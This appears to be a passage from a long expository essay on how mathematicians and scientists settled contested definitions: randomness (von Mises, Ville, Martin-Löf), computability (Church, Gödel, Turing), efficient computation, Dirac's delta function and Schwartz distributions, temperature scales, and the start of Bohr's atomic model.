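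Van Lambalgen also thinks that Fréchet assumed what he needed to prove. Fréchet regarded a coin's probability as a physical property that frequencies merely reveal. On that view, a random sequence should obey every law that holds with probability one, so it is arbitrary to require stable frequencies but not the law of the iterated logarithm. Von Mises took stable frequencies from experience rather than deriving them from a law, and he defined probability by them, so he had no reason to demand that collectives obey the other laws. Besides, no sequence can obey every law that holds with probability one, since each individual sequence has probability zero.

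The defence is weaker on gambling. Von Mises justified his second axiom by the impossibility of a successful gambling system, and a martingale is a gambling system in the ordinary sense. Van Lambalgen accepts this criticism but calls it unimportant, because the axioms were meant to yield the laws of probability and they do. His reply supports the theory as a tool for calculation, but not the claim that the second axiom expresses the principle von Mises based it on.

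Others still side with von Mises. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) treats Ville's theorem as no real problem, although it also holds that a frequency theory can do without the second axiom. In *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, Zaffora Blando (2015) agrees with van Lambalgen that the usual criticisms persuade only people who already reject the frequency view. But she finds other objections to that view convincing, particularly because von Mises wanted to reconnect probability with experience.

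Ville's sequence refutes von Mises's axioms as an account of what randomness is, but not as a basis for calculating with frequencies. Unlike a hollow cube, it is therefore a counterexample only when the definition is meant for a certain purpose.

Wald suggested a way to strengthen collectives. He called a rule singular if it has probability zero of selecting infinitely many tosses of a real coin. One example is the rule that selects every toss until the 1s first fall behind, which they almost certainly do at some point. Wald proposed to reject any sequence from which a singular rule on the list selects infinitely many tosses, and this would exclude Ville's sequence. Fréchet admired the idea but objected that it spoiled the simplicity of the original theory, and apparently nobody took it further.

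### Leaving randomness undefined

Most mathematicians had a simpler option by then. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov published axioms that do not mention random sequences. Each event has a probability, a number that is never negative and is 1 for the event that includes every possible outcome. If no two events in a finite or infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Any probabilities that meet these conditions are allowed, so the axioms apply to a loaded die as well as a fair one.

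Von Mises's axioms can be proved as theorems from these axioms. Borel had already shown in 1909 that, with probability one, the proportion of heads in independent tosses approaches the probability of heads. In 1936 Joseph Doob proved that applying a selection rule to independent tosses leaves their probabilities unchanged. It follows that, with probability one, no rule in a given countable list changes the limiting proportion. Mathematicians could therefore keep nearly everything they wanted from collectives without defining them.

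Kolmogorov thought von Mises was partly right. He wrote that he had chosen his own axioms for simplicity, while von Mises had aimed for the closest link with experience, and he largely followed von Mises in explaining how probability theory applies to the world. In a 1939 letter to Fréchet he distinguished three theories. The first deals with very large finite collectives and approximately stable frequencies. He thought that only this theory describes experience truthfully, but that nobody could make it fully formal. The second, von Mises's theory of infinite collectives, is an idealisation of the first. The third is Kolmogorov's own axiomatic theory, which can be connected to the first directly, so he saw no need to go through infinite collectives.

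Kolmogorov's approach has a drawback, which Terwijn (2015) illustrates in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness* with two sequences of 50 tosses, one all 0s and the other from a real coin. A fair coin produces each with probability 1/2^50, so the axioms give no reason to call one more random than the other. Few probabilists in the 1940s and 1950s seem to have minded. Van Lambalgen observes in another chapter, *A New Start*, that once they had accepted Kolmogorov's foundation, they no longer needed a definition of randomness.

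Ville's definition disappeared along with the one it was meant to improve. Fréchet had explained Ville's version so briefly at Geneva that von Mises admitted he did not understand it. Ville could not publish his proofs until his thesis was accepted, and he defended it only in March 1939. He soon joined the army, was then held in a German prison camp, and moved to other subjects after the war. Church's 1940 paper, which many people regarded as the definitive treatment of collectives, did not mention him. When the Paris Faculty of Sciences appointed Ville to a chair in 1959, a colleague's report praised his thesis for helping to clarify measure theory, although the thesis was not about measure theory.

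Doob reviewed Ville's book in 1939, adopted its concept of a martingale with full credit to Ville, and developed it within Kolmogorov's framework. Martingales became increasingly central to probability theory, where most of their uses have nothing to do with defining a random sequence.

### The definition returns

By 1963 Kolmogorov had changed his mind on one point in his letter and thought that a theory of finite collectives could be formal after all, because there are few simple selection rules. A long finite sequence could count as random if no simple rule changes its proportion of 1s by much. To define "simple", he needed a measure of complexity. By 1965 he had defined the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and suggested that the most complex strings are the random ones. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached the same measure independently.

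Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish student who had come to Moscow to work with Kolmogorov, tried to extend this idea to infinite sequences. His first attempt failed because no sequence keeps its complexity as high as the definition required. He then turned to properties of probability zero. Every sequence has some of these, but a random sequence can avoid those that an algorithm can test for. Given any ε > 0, such an algorithm lists events that cover every sequence with the property and whose probabilities add up to at most ε. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it has none of the properties that can be tested for in this way. This excludes Ville's counterexamples, since an algorithm can work out how many tosses it takes for the probability that the 1s have never been behind to fall below ε. Martin-Löf published the definition in 1966 and proved that a single universal test rules out every sequence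 that any other test rules out.

Claus-Peter Schnorr connected this definition with betting a few years later, although he had never read Ville's book. He proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no martingale of a certain kind wins an unlimited amount on it. An algorithm must be able to approximate the martingale's values from below, but it need not be able to compute how close the approximations are. Schnorr thought this too permissive, because the gambler may be unable to calculate her own bets. He preferred tests in which the total probability of the listed events is exactly ε, so that an algorithm can also compute how much probability is still to be listed. There are fewer such tests, and more sequences pass them all. Those that do are now called Schnorr random.

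The two definitions are still rivals. Zaffora Blando finds that neither Schnorr's criticism nor a later one, which favours an even stricter definition, is conclusive. She recommends accepting several notions of randomness for different purposes. Terwijn likewise says that randomness is always relative to a chosen class of tests. He traces that insight back to von Mises, Wald and Church, whose sequences mathematicians now call "stochastic" instead of random.

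With the new definitions, researchers could also measure how weak the old one was. Kolmogorov announced in 1967 that some sequences satisfy Church's definition with p = 1/2 although the complexity of their first n terms grows only in proportion to log n. For a typical sequence it grows in proportion to n, so some of the sequences Church's definition counts as random are highly compressible.

But a stricter definition does not necessarily offer more protection. Van Lambalgen imagines a casino that wins whenever a coin shows 1 and issues a new coin every day. Each coin is biased towards 1, but the bias on day n shrinks like 1/√n. An inspector tosses each day's coin once and checks whether the record looks random. The record almost certainly passes Church's test but fails Martin-Löf's. The casino then makes the bias shrink like 1/n instead, and the record passes both tests, even though gamblers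 still face a biased coin every day. No definition of a random sequence can fix this, because the inspector has the wrong data.

### What mathematicians would have lost without collectives

Without collectives, mathematicians would probably still have Kolmogorov's axioms. Shafer and Vovk trace the axioms mainly to Borel's work on infinite sequences of trials and Fréchet's abstract theory of measure, neither of which needed collectives. Mathematicians would probably have developed the idea of string complexity too, since Solomonoff came to it through the problem of prediction, and Chaitin was still a teenager when he first suggested that incompressible strings are random.

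It is less certain that Martin-Löf's definition depended on von Mises's. He did not know the work of Wald, Church or Ville when he found it, and he took the idea of avoiding properties of probability zero from Borel. But he built on questions that Kolmogorov had returned to because of von Mises. Martingales owe the most to collectives, because Ville invented them to repair von Mises's definition. Someone else might have introduced them for another reason, but it is hard to say when.

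The results that lasted did not depend on how mathematicians eventually filled the gap in von Mises's definition. Wald and Ville proved theorems about every countable collection of selection rules, and Doob proved his for any selection rule, so these theorems still mattered after the definition fell out of use. Von Mises had stated the gap openly enough for others to see that they needed to cover all the ways of filling it.

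Probabilists may also have given up on collectives too early. Bienvenu and his coauthors note that applying Wald's neglected 1938 proposal to the computable singular rules leaves exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences. Wald's proposal and Church's choice of rules were both in print by 1940, but nobody combined them, and Martin-Löf's definition appeared 26 years later.

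## Whether to hold out for a convincing definition: computability

When Alonzo Church limited gamblers to computable rules in his 1940 definition of a random sequence, he could take the meaning of "computable" for granted. Logicians were still arguing about it in 1934, when Church proposed a definition and Kurt Gödel refused to accept it. Church and his students kept proving theorems with it anyway. Nearly all logicians now think that his definition picked out the right functions, which raises the question of whether Gödel's refusal achieved anything.

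Logicians wanted to define calculation by rule. They call a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without ingenuity, to reach the answer in finitely many steps. Long multiplication is an example. A formal definition became urgent because David Hilbert had asked for an effective method of deciding whether any given formula of basic logic is provable. Someone who found such a method could present it without a formal definition, but to prove that none exists, logicians first had to know what counts as a method.

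### A definition that was too narrow

Primitive recursion defines a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. For multiplication, the two equations are

0 × y = 0
(x + 1) × y = (x × y) + y.

The general scheme, which Soare, in *Computability and Recursion*, sets out, builds a new function f from two functions p and q that are already on hand:

f(0, y) = p(y)
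f(n + 1, y) = q(n, y, f(n, y)).

A function is primitive recursive if one can build it in finitely many steps by using this scheme and feeding functions into one another, starting from constants, the function that adds 1, and the functions that pick out one of several inputs. Almost every function in ordinary arithmetic is primitive recursive.

In 1928 Hilbert's former student Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that is not. A later, simpler version has three equations:

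A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)).

Anyone can calculate its values by following the equations. For example, A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) = A(0, A(0, 1)) = A(0, 2) = 3. The values soon become enormous, but the calculation always ends, because the equations replace each A with others that have a smaller first input, or the same first input and a smaller second one.

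| m | A(m, n) | A(m, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2n + 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2^(n+3) − 3 | 29 |
| 4 | a tower of n + 3 twos, minus 3 | 2^65536 − 3, which has 19,729 digits |

Each step in building a primitive recursive function can move it up by only a limited number of rows in this table. Since the number of steps is finite, every primitive recursive function f of one input stays below some row m, meaning that f(n) < A(m, n) for every n. If A were primitive recursive, A(n, n) would be too, and some m would give A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n. Setting n = m then gives A(m, m) < A(m, m), which is impossible.

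Gödel knew about this gap and used primitive recursive functions anyway in his 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a formal system for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. He needed only enough functions to represent formulas and proofs as numbers, and the narrow definition included them. But it also made his result less general. The original theorem covered one particular system, and Gödel later said that he could extend it to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic only because of Alan Turing's work.

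### Princeton and Cambridge, 1934 to 1936

Church's definition came out of a failed project. Around 1930 he designed a new logic as a foundation for mathematics. Zach, in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, quotes a 1932 letter in which Church told Gödel that long enough use of the system without a contradiction would provide as much evidence for it as there was for its main rival. By November 1934 his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser had found a contradiction. However, the system is consistent without its logical axioms, and what remains is the lambda-calculus.

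In the lambda-calculus, numbers are operations, and calculating means substituting expressions into one another. The number 2 is the operation of applying any function f twice, and 3 is the operation of applying it three times. Their sum is the operation of applying f three times and then twice more. A function is lambda-definable if some expression yields all its values in this way. Kleene found lambda-definitions for so many functions that in late 1933 or early 1934 Church proposed that every effectively calculable function is lambda-definable.

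Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, called Church's proposal to define effective calculability as lambda-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory" (Sieg, 2006, *Gödel's Conflicting Approaches to Effective Calculability*). He suggested leaving effective calculability undefined, stating its generally accepted properties as axioms, and working from them. Church replied that if Gödel proposed any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would prove that lambda-definability included it.

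Gödel presented his own candidate in his Princeton lectures that spring, adapting a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. He called a function general recursive if a set of equations defines it and fixed substitution rules derive exactly one value for each input. Ackermann's three equations meet this condition. But Gödel offered the definition as an account of recursion, not of everything a person could calculate by rule, and he later wrote that he had been "not at all convinced" that it covered even all recursions.

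Church was more confident, and in April 1935 he announced his thesis again, now identifying the effectively calculable functions with Gödel's general recursive ones. In a paper published in 1936, Kleene proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the lambda-definable ones, a proof Zach traces to Gödel's scepticism. Also in 1936, while Gödel was still unconvinced, Church used the thesis to conclude that the method Hilbert wanted does not exist.

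Turing was working on Hilbert's problem in Cambridge, unaware of any of this. He was 22 when he heard Max Newman lecture on it in the spring of 1935, and a year later he gave Newman a solution based on his own definition of computability. When he learned of Church's work, he added a proof that the two definitions agree. Gödel accepted Turing's definition.

### What Turing added

Turing's definition covers the same functions as Church's, but he gave a reason to believe that none were missing. He began with a person doing sums by rote, which was then an ordinary job whose holders were known as computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out his assumptions in detail. In short:

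1. The person writes symbols in squares on paper and can distinguish only finitely many kinds of symbol.
2. She can see only a limited number of squares at once, and can shift her attention only a limited distance at a time.
3. Her next action depends only on the symbols she sees and her state of mind, and only finitely many states matter.
4. All her work breaks down into elementary operations, each of which changes at most one symbol.

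If a person calculating by rule uses finitely many symbols, sees a limited number of squares at a time and has finitely many states of mind, a finite table can list everything she might do. With 12 symbols, three visible squares and 20 states of mind, the table needs 12³ × 20 = 34,560 rows. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time and a finite table of instructions. It can imitate the person by reading the three squares one after another and using its internal settings in place of her states of mind. A Turing machine can therefore compute any function that she can calculate by rule.

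Turing addressed the possible objection that states of mind can do more than settings of a machine. He argued that a person doing a computation could stop after any step and leave a note explaining how to continue, so the next step would depend only on the note and the symbols on the paper.

Church had also tried to argue for his definition directly. He treated a calculation as a series of steps in a logical system and assumed that every step is recursive. Soare calls this assumption the fatal weakness of the argument, because Church gave no reason why a step that follows a rule must be recursive. Turing explained that the steps must be simple because a person can take in only a limited amount at once. This seems to have convinced Gödel, who later said that logicians had not seen the concept sharply until Turing "brought us to the right perspective".

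Turing did not claim to have proved his assumptions, and called all such arguments appeals to intuition. His student Robin Gandy thought Turing had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a tape. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its states might increase without limit. This objection is a reason to doubt that all thinking is calculation, but it hardly applies to a person following fixed rules.

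Logicians eventually tried Gödel's plan of starting from axioms. Gandy published a set in 1980 that also covers machines working on many symbols at once, and others, including Sieg, followed in 2008. Versions of Church's thesis can be proved from such axioms, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proof will persuade only people who already accept that the axioms describe effective calculation. Gödel's plan took more than forty years to carry out, and people who doubted that the definition fit the informal concept can now doubt the axioms for the same reason.

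### What agreement among definitions proves

Church thought the agreement between lambda-definability and recursiveness was evidence for both. Many other definitions have since turned out to cover the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel was unimpressed and asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?"

Primitive recursion shows that he had a point. In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is set before the loop starts. These programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, though the two definitions look quite different. Both leave out Ackermann's function, which is computable.

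Kleene had a more demanding test. Suppose some effective method lists functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, each with a value for every input. Then f_n(n) + 1 is also calculable, but it is not on the list, because it differs from each f_n at the input n. All the primitive recursive definitions can be listed, so this is another way to show that primitive recursion is too narrow. When Church proposed his thesis, Kleene tried to refute it with the same argument and could not. Some lambda-expressions never yield a value, and no effective method can remove exactly those from the list, so someone trying to calculate f_n(n) + 1 might wait forever. Kleene recalled that he became a supporter of the thesis overnight. His failure seems better evidence for the thesis than another equivalent definition would have been, because the test could have exposed a definition that was too narrow.

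The definitions were also less independent than their number suggests. Church, Kleene and Gödel knew one another's work and used the same methods of coding. Turing worked separately, as did Emil Post, who described a very similar device in 1936. But all of them assumed that a calculation finishes after finitely many separate steps, and this assumption limits what can be computed. A machine that took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could therefore find out whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in every case. It would write "no", imitate the other machine, and change the answer to "yes" if that machine stopped.

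Nobody can calculate like that, so the example doesn't threaten Church's thesis. It does count against using the agreement as evidence about every conceivable machine, as the computer scientist Allen Newell did. Still, such agreement isn't automatic. Gödel remarked in 1946 that earlier attempts to define notions such as provability had given different results for different formal languages. The agreement over computability is good evidence that the choice of notation doesn't matter, but showing that the shared assumptions fit calculation by rule requires an argument like Turing's.

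### Whether there was a right answer to find

Turing compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word that people understand well enough until they have to decide whether it covers tomatoes, coal or fossilised trees. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described something similar in 1945, when he wrote that most everyday concepts have open texture, meaning that their past use does not settle how they apply in every possible case. If a creature looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, past use of the word "cat" would not settle whether it was one.

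Stewart Shapiro argued in 2006 that before the 1930s, ordinary usage did not settle whether a function is computable if working out a value would take longer than the universe has existed, or if nobody can prove that the method always finishes. Turing's definition counts both kinds of function as computable, provided that the method does always finish. On Shapiro's view, logicians partly decided what the word would mean, much as geometers did with "polyhedron". The logician Wilfrid Hodges likewise suggested that readers of Turing's paper come away with new intuitions and can no longer check the definition against their old ones. Gödel believed instead that the concept had been there all along and Turing had helped people see it.

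Open texture would help explain why agreement came so quickly after 1936, but it cannot make every definition acceptable. People could already calculate Ackermann's function by rule in 1928, so a definition that left it out was wrong however the unclear cases were settled. If Shapiro is right about those cases, somebody had to propose how to settle them and give others a reason to agree, and Gödel could not have settled them just by thinking harder about what "calculable" meant.

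### Who was right to wait

Church's group has the better record of results. Because Turing's definition covers the same functions, every theorem they had proved about lambda-definable functions was also a theorem about Turing-computable ones. But this depended on their definition picking out the right functions. If it had been too narrow, their proofs that particular functions are calculable would still have held, since each one supplied a method. But Church's answer to Hilbert would have shown only that no lambda-definable method decides which formulas are provable, and some other effective method might have done it. Post saw the danger in 1936 and complained that presenting the thesis as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

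Gödel's refusal was useful because it led to Kleene's equivalence proof, and it did very little harm since other people kept working. But Gödel had stated a correct definition in 1934 without recognising it. If everyone had shared his standards, the theory would have been delayed at least until Turing's work.

Turing's paper is the best evidence in this case for finding the right concept first, because he examined the informal notion directly and his analysis persuaded a sceptic whom equivalence proofs had not. He worked independently of Church and Gödel, so neither Church's willingness to go ahead nor Gödel's caution led him to it. But he did want to prove a particular theorem, that no method could solve Hilbert's problem. To prove it, he had to say something about all possible methods, which gave him a reason to ask what a person calculating by rule can do.

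### Efficient computation

Turing's definition puts no limit on time, so computer scientists needed another one for problems that a machine can solve in practice. They usually use polynomial time, although no one has justified it with an argument like Turing's, and they know that it is wrong in two ways. It includes useless n^100 algorithms, and it excludes the simplex method for linear programming, which solves most practical problems quickly. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the standard version of the simplex method takes exponentially many steps.

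Theorists have organised a large field around the definition anyway, mainly because it is convenient in proofs. If one polynomial algorithm passes its output to another, the combination is still polynomial, since (n^a)^b = n^(ab). A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would not have this property. Polynomial time also depends little on the type of computer. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string reads the same backwards, while one with two tapes needs only about n, but both are polynomial. Theorists can therefore prove, without specifying a machine, that a polynomial algorithm for any one of thousands of problems would yield polynomial algorithms for all the others.

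Definitions of polynomial time on different ordinary computers agree with one another, just as definitions of computability do, but nobody believes they capture exactly what "efficient" means. This is perhaps the clearest sign that agreement among definitions can make a concept useful without making it correct. The mismatch does little harm because anyone who doubts that a program is fast enough can time it.

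Theorists of efficiency also build on unproved assumptions, and one of the most widely used was refuted in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis by finding algorithms whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Hundreds of theorems had the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". They remain valid, but they are no longer evidence that the problems are hard. For some problems the conclusion is now false, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several that now have faster algorithms as a result. Many other results survive in a weaker form. Brunner, Demaine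 and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, derive them from a weaker hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only exponents such as n^0.99, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers others from a different assumption. The replacements work because the old proofs translate one problem into another, and a translation stays correct however fast the best algorithm is. Practice has not changed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

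## Whether results survive a change of definition: physics

When a hypothesis in complexity theory fails, theorists can save many results because the proofs that assumed it are still valid. Physicists often have no valid proof to rely on. From 1927 they calculated with Paul Dirac's delta function, whose defining properties contradict one another, and they got correct answers for almost two decades before a mathematician explained why.

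### The delta function

Dirac wanted to describe quantities concentrated at a single point, such as the force of an instantaneous blow. He required that

δ(x) = 0 for x ≠ 0, and ∫ δ(x) dx = 1,

where the integral covers the whole line. For any continuous function f, it should follow that ∫ f(x)δ(x) dx = f(0), because only the value of f at 0 can matter.

No ordinary function can be zero everywhere except at 0 and also have an integral of 1, as δ is supposed to. If the value at 0 is a finite number h, the area under the graph fits inside a rectangle of height h and width w, however small w is, so the area is 0. Making the value infinite doesn't help, because 2δ would also be infinite at 0 and zero everywhere else. It would then be the same function as δ, although its integral is 2.

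In *The Physical Interpretation of the Quantum Dynamics* (1927), Dirac warned that δ "is not a proper function" but said that physicists could use it without getting incorrect results. In his later textbook, which *A Cauchy-Dirac delta function* (Katz and Tall, 2012) quotes at length, he pictured δ by starting with a function that is zero outside an interval of length ε and so large inside it that its integral is 1. He then let ε shrink to zero. Cauchy had used an infinitely narrow spike in much the same way in 1827.

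John von Neumann complained that Dirac's δ function was a "mathematical fiction" and built a rigorous framework for quantum mechanics without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Theory and Mathematical Rigor* (2004) gives two reasons why Dirac was not worried. No inconsistency arises as long as people use δ only under an integral sign and never ask for its value at a point. They can also always replace it with a well-defined expression, though this makes the argument longer and harder to read.

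A weight on a spring shows how such a calculation goes. Choose units in which the weight has mass 1 and its position x obeys x″ + x = force. The weight is at rest until somebody taps it with a hammer at time 0, giving it one unit of momentum. If the tap is instantaneous, the equation is

x″ + x = δ(t).

1. Before the tap, x = 0.
2. Integrate both sides over a very short time around the tap. The right side gives 1. On the left, the integral of x″ is the change in velocity, and the integral of x is negligible because the weight has hardly moved. So the velocity jumps from 0 to 1.
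3. After the tap there is no force. A weight that starts at position 0 with velocity 1 then moves as x = sin t.

Anyone can check this answer without δ. A steady push of 10 units lasting 0.1 units of time delivers the same momentum. The ordinary equation then gives swings of size 0.9996 instead of 1, and shorter pushes with the same momentum give sizes even closer to 1.

### Schwartz's definition

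In 1945 Laurent Schwartz found a consistent definition by no longer treating δ as a function of x. His version takes a whole function as its input. The permitted inputs, called test functions, are infinitely differentiable and equal zero outside some finite interval. A distribution is a rule T that assigns a number to every test function φ and is

- linear, so that T(aφ + bψ) = aT(φ) + bT(ψ) for all numbers a and b;
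- continuous, so that if test functions φₙ converge to φ, together with all their derivatives and within one fixed interval, the numbers T(φₙ) converge to T(φ).

An ordinary function f becomes the distribution that assigns ∫ f(x)φ(x) dx to φ. The delta function becomes the rule δ(φ) = φ(0), which assigns to φ its value at 0 and involves no contradiction. The derivative of a distribution T is defined by T′(φ) = −T(φ′). For a smooth function this is integration by parts, and the formula also defines a derivative for functions that jump.

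Now the spring again. Let x be 0 before the tap and sin t after it. Applying the rule for derivatives twice turns x″(φ) into ∫ xφ″ dt, so the equation x″ + x = δ says that, for every test function φ,

∫ sin t φ″(t) dt + ∫ sin t φ(t) dt = φ(0),

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. Integrating the first one by parts twice gives φ(0) − ∫ sin t φ(t) dt. The two remaining integrals cancel, which leaves φ(0), as required.

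The answer is the same because Schwartz in effect built Dirac's precaution into the definition. A distribution has no value at a point, so nobody can use such a value by mistake. Brown (2006) reports in *Paul A.M. Dirac's The Principles of Quantum Mechanics* that Schwartz then read some theoretical physics and was awed by how far physicists had gone with distributions before mathematicians had "given them the right".

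### Products of delta functions

Multiplication did not survive the change of definition. For example, the energy that the hammer gives the weight is the integral of force times velocity. Since the force is δ(t), the integral should equal the velocity at time 0, but the velocity jumps from 0 to 1 at that moment. Neither Dirac's rule nor Schwartz's definition gives the correct energy, which is ½ because the weight has unit mass and ends up moving at speed 1.

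Squaring δ causes a worse problem. A box of width ε and height 1/ε has area 1, but its square has height 1/ε² and area 1/ε, which grows without limit as the box narrows. Physicists cannot avoid such expressions, because they appear in quantum field theory when a calculation includes a field's interaction with itself.

Schwartz proved in 1954 that no definition can allow all these products and keep the usual rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short version of the argument. Multiplying δ by the function x gives 0, because the result assigns 0 × φ(0) to every φ. There is also a distribution P that plays the part of 1/x. It assigns to φ the integral of φ(x)/x with a small symmetric gap around 0, in the limit as the gap closes, and Px = 1. If products of distributions were associative, it would follow that

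0 = P(xδ) = (Px)δ = 1δ = δ,

which is false, since δ(φ) = φ(0) is not always 0.

So any repair has to give something up. Jean-François Colombeau constructed a larger system in which every two distributions have a product, although the product may not be a distribution itself. In his system, the product of two merely continuous functions can differ from their ordinary product by an infinitesimal amount. Researchers have used it to study shock waves, where the equations multiply quantities that jump. Dirac's δ therefore has more than one rigorous replacement, and the right one depends on what people want to calculate.

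### Thermometers that cannot check themselves

Temperature posed a harder problem, because researchers needed a thermometer to check their thermometers. In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang explains how they solved it.

Suppose we define temperature by mercury in a glass tube. We mark its level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the distance into 100 equal degrees. This assumes that mercury expands evenly. Testing the assumption would require plotting the volume of mercury against the true temperature, which nobody can know without a thermometer they already trust.

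Thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 can differ widely in between, depending on the fluid they use. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on the book of the same name, reports that when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26.

In 1772 the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true midpoint of the temperature scale by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his scale water boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which can't be tested without a thermometer. Many of his successors believed that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric, but their theories did not settle the matter.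 John Dalton's implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's that they were cooler.

Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by asking for less. He did not try to show that a thermometer was true, only that thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another, which he called comparability. His test needed almost no theory of heat. It assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time, so if two mercury thermometers disagree about it, at least one is wrong. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of different glass:

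| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers agreed with each other much better. Regnault filled one with air at about three-quarters of the density of the air in another, and up to 340 degrees their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

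Comparability does not show that air expands evenly, because all air thermometers could share the same error. Kreisel likewise worried that the definitions of computability could all share an error. Regnault also could not say that gases in general give the true temperature, because when his air thermometer read 320.68, one filled with a sulphurous gas read 317.73. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo stresses that there was no final proof, since one can always think of something else to vary, so Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

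### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He began with Sadi Carnot's theory of an ideal heat engine, which wastes nothing as heat passes from a hot place to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work such an engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. In 1848 Thomson defined degrees so that a unit of heat falling by one degree always yields the same work.

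Carnot's theory treated heat like water driving a mill, with as much coming out as went in. James Joule persuaded Thomson that the engine converts some of the heat into work. In 1854 Thomson therefore proposed a different definition,

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that the engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. An ideal engine running between boiling and freezing water would take in 373 units of heat, give out 273 and turn the other 100 into work.

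Thomson's two definitions of temperature disagree considerably. According to the NYU slides, 200 degrees on the air thermometer is about 180 on his first scale, while his second stays within half a degree of the air thermometer up to 300 degrees.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, but the second definition implies that an ideal gas, whose molecules would not attract one another, would expand exactly in proportion to T. Joule and Thomson forced real gases through a narrow opening to find out how far they depart from this. Air cools slightly, whereas an ideal gas would keep its temperature. They used the amount of cooling to calculate corrections to the air thermometer of about 0.04 degrees at 40 degrees and 0.41 degrees at 300 degrees.

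There was still a circle, because the correction depends on the temperature it is supposed to correct. A formula from 1887, which the slides credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, gives the relation between a gas's pressure p, volume v and absolute temperature T as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³.

Here R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the melting point of ice. Calculating φ already requires T, so one starts with the uncorrected reading of the air thermometer, calculates φ, uses it to correct the reading, and repeats. This works because φ is tiny, changing the temperature by about 0.17 degrees at the boiling point of water and normal pressure. If the starting value is a degree wrong, the corrected value is wrong by only about a thousandth of a degree.

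Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. People adopt a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct the standard. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he traces the process back to bodily sensation. People first trusted tubes of liquid because the liquid rose when they felt warmer. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both in a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The tube gives one reading, so people came to trust it over sensation, even though sensation was their original reason for trusting it.

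He also holds that absolute temperature had no exact "real" values for physicists to approach until they had connected the concept to actual measurements. That is plausible for the numbers, since Thomson's first scale was as independent of particular substances as his second. It is less plausible for the question of which of two bodies is hotter, and the thermometers mostly agreed about that from the beginning.

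### Bohr's atom

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom had a more serious fault than an uneven scale. An electron circling a nucleus should, under the physics of the time, radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus in less than a millisecond, as Science News' *When the atom went quantum* explains. Bohr used ordinary mechanics to calculate the orbits, but declared that an electron in certain orbits does not radiate. It emits light only when it jumps from one allowed orbit to another. For jumps from orbit n to orbit 2 in hydrogen, this gives

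1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and R is about 10.97 million per metre. With n = 3 the wavelength is 656 nanometres, which matches hydrogen's red line. Spectroscopists already knew the formula, but Bohr could calculate R from Planck's constant and the charge and mass of the electron.

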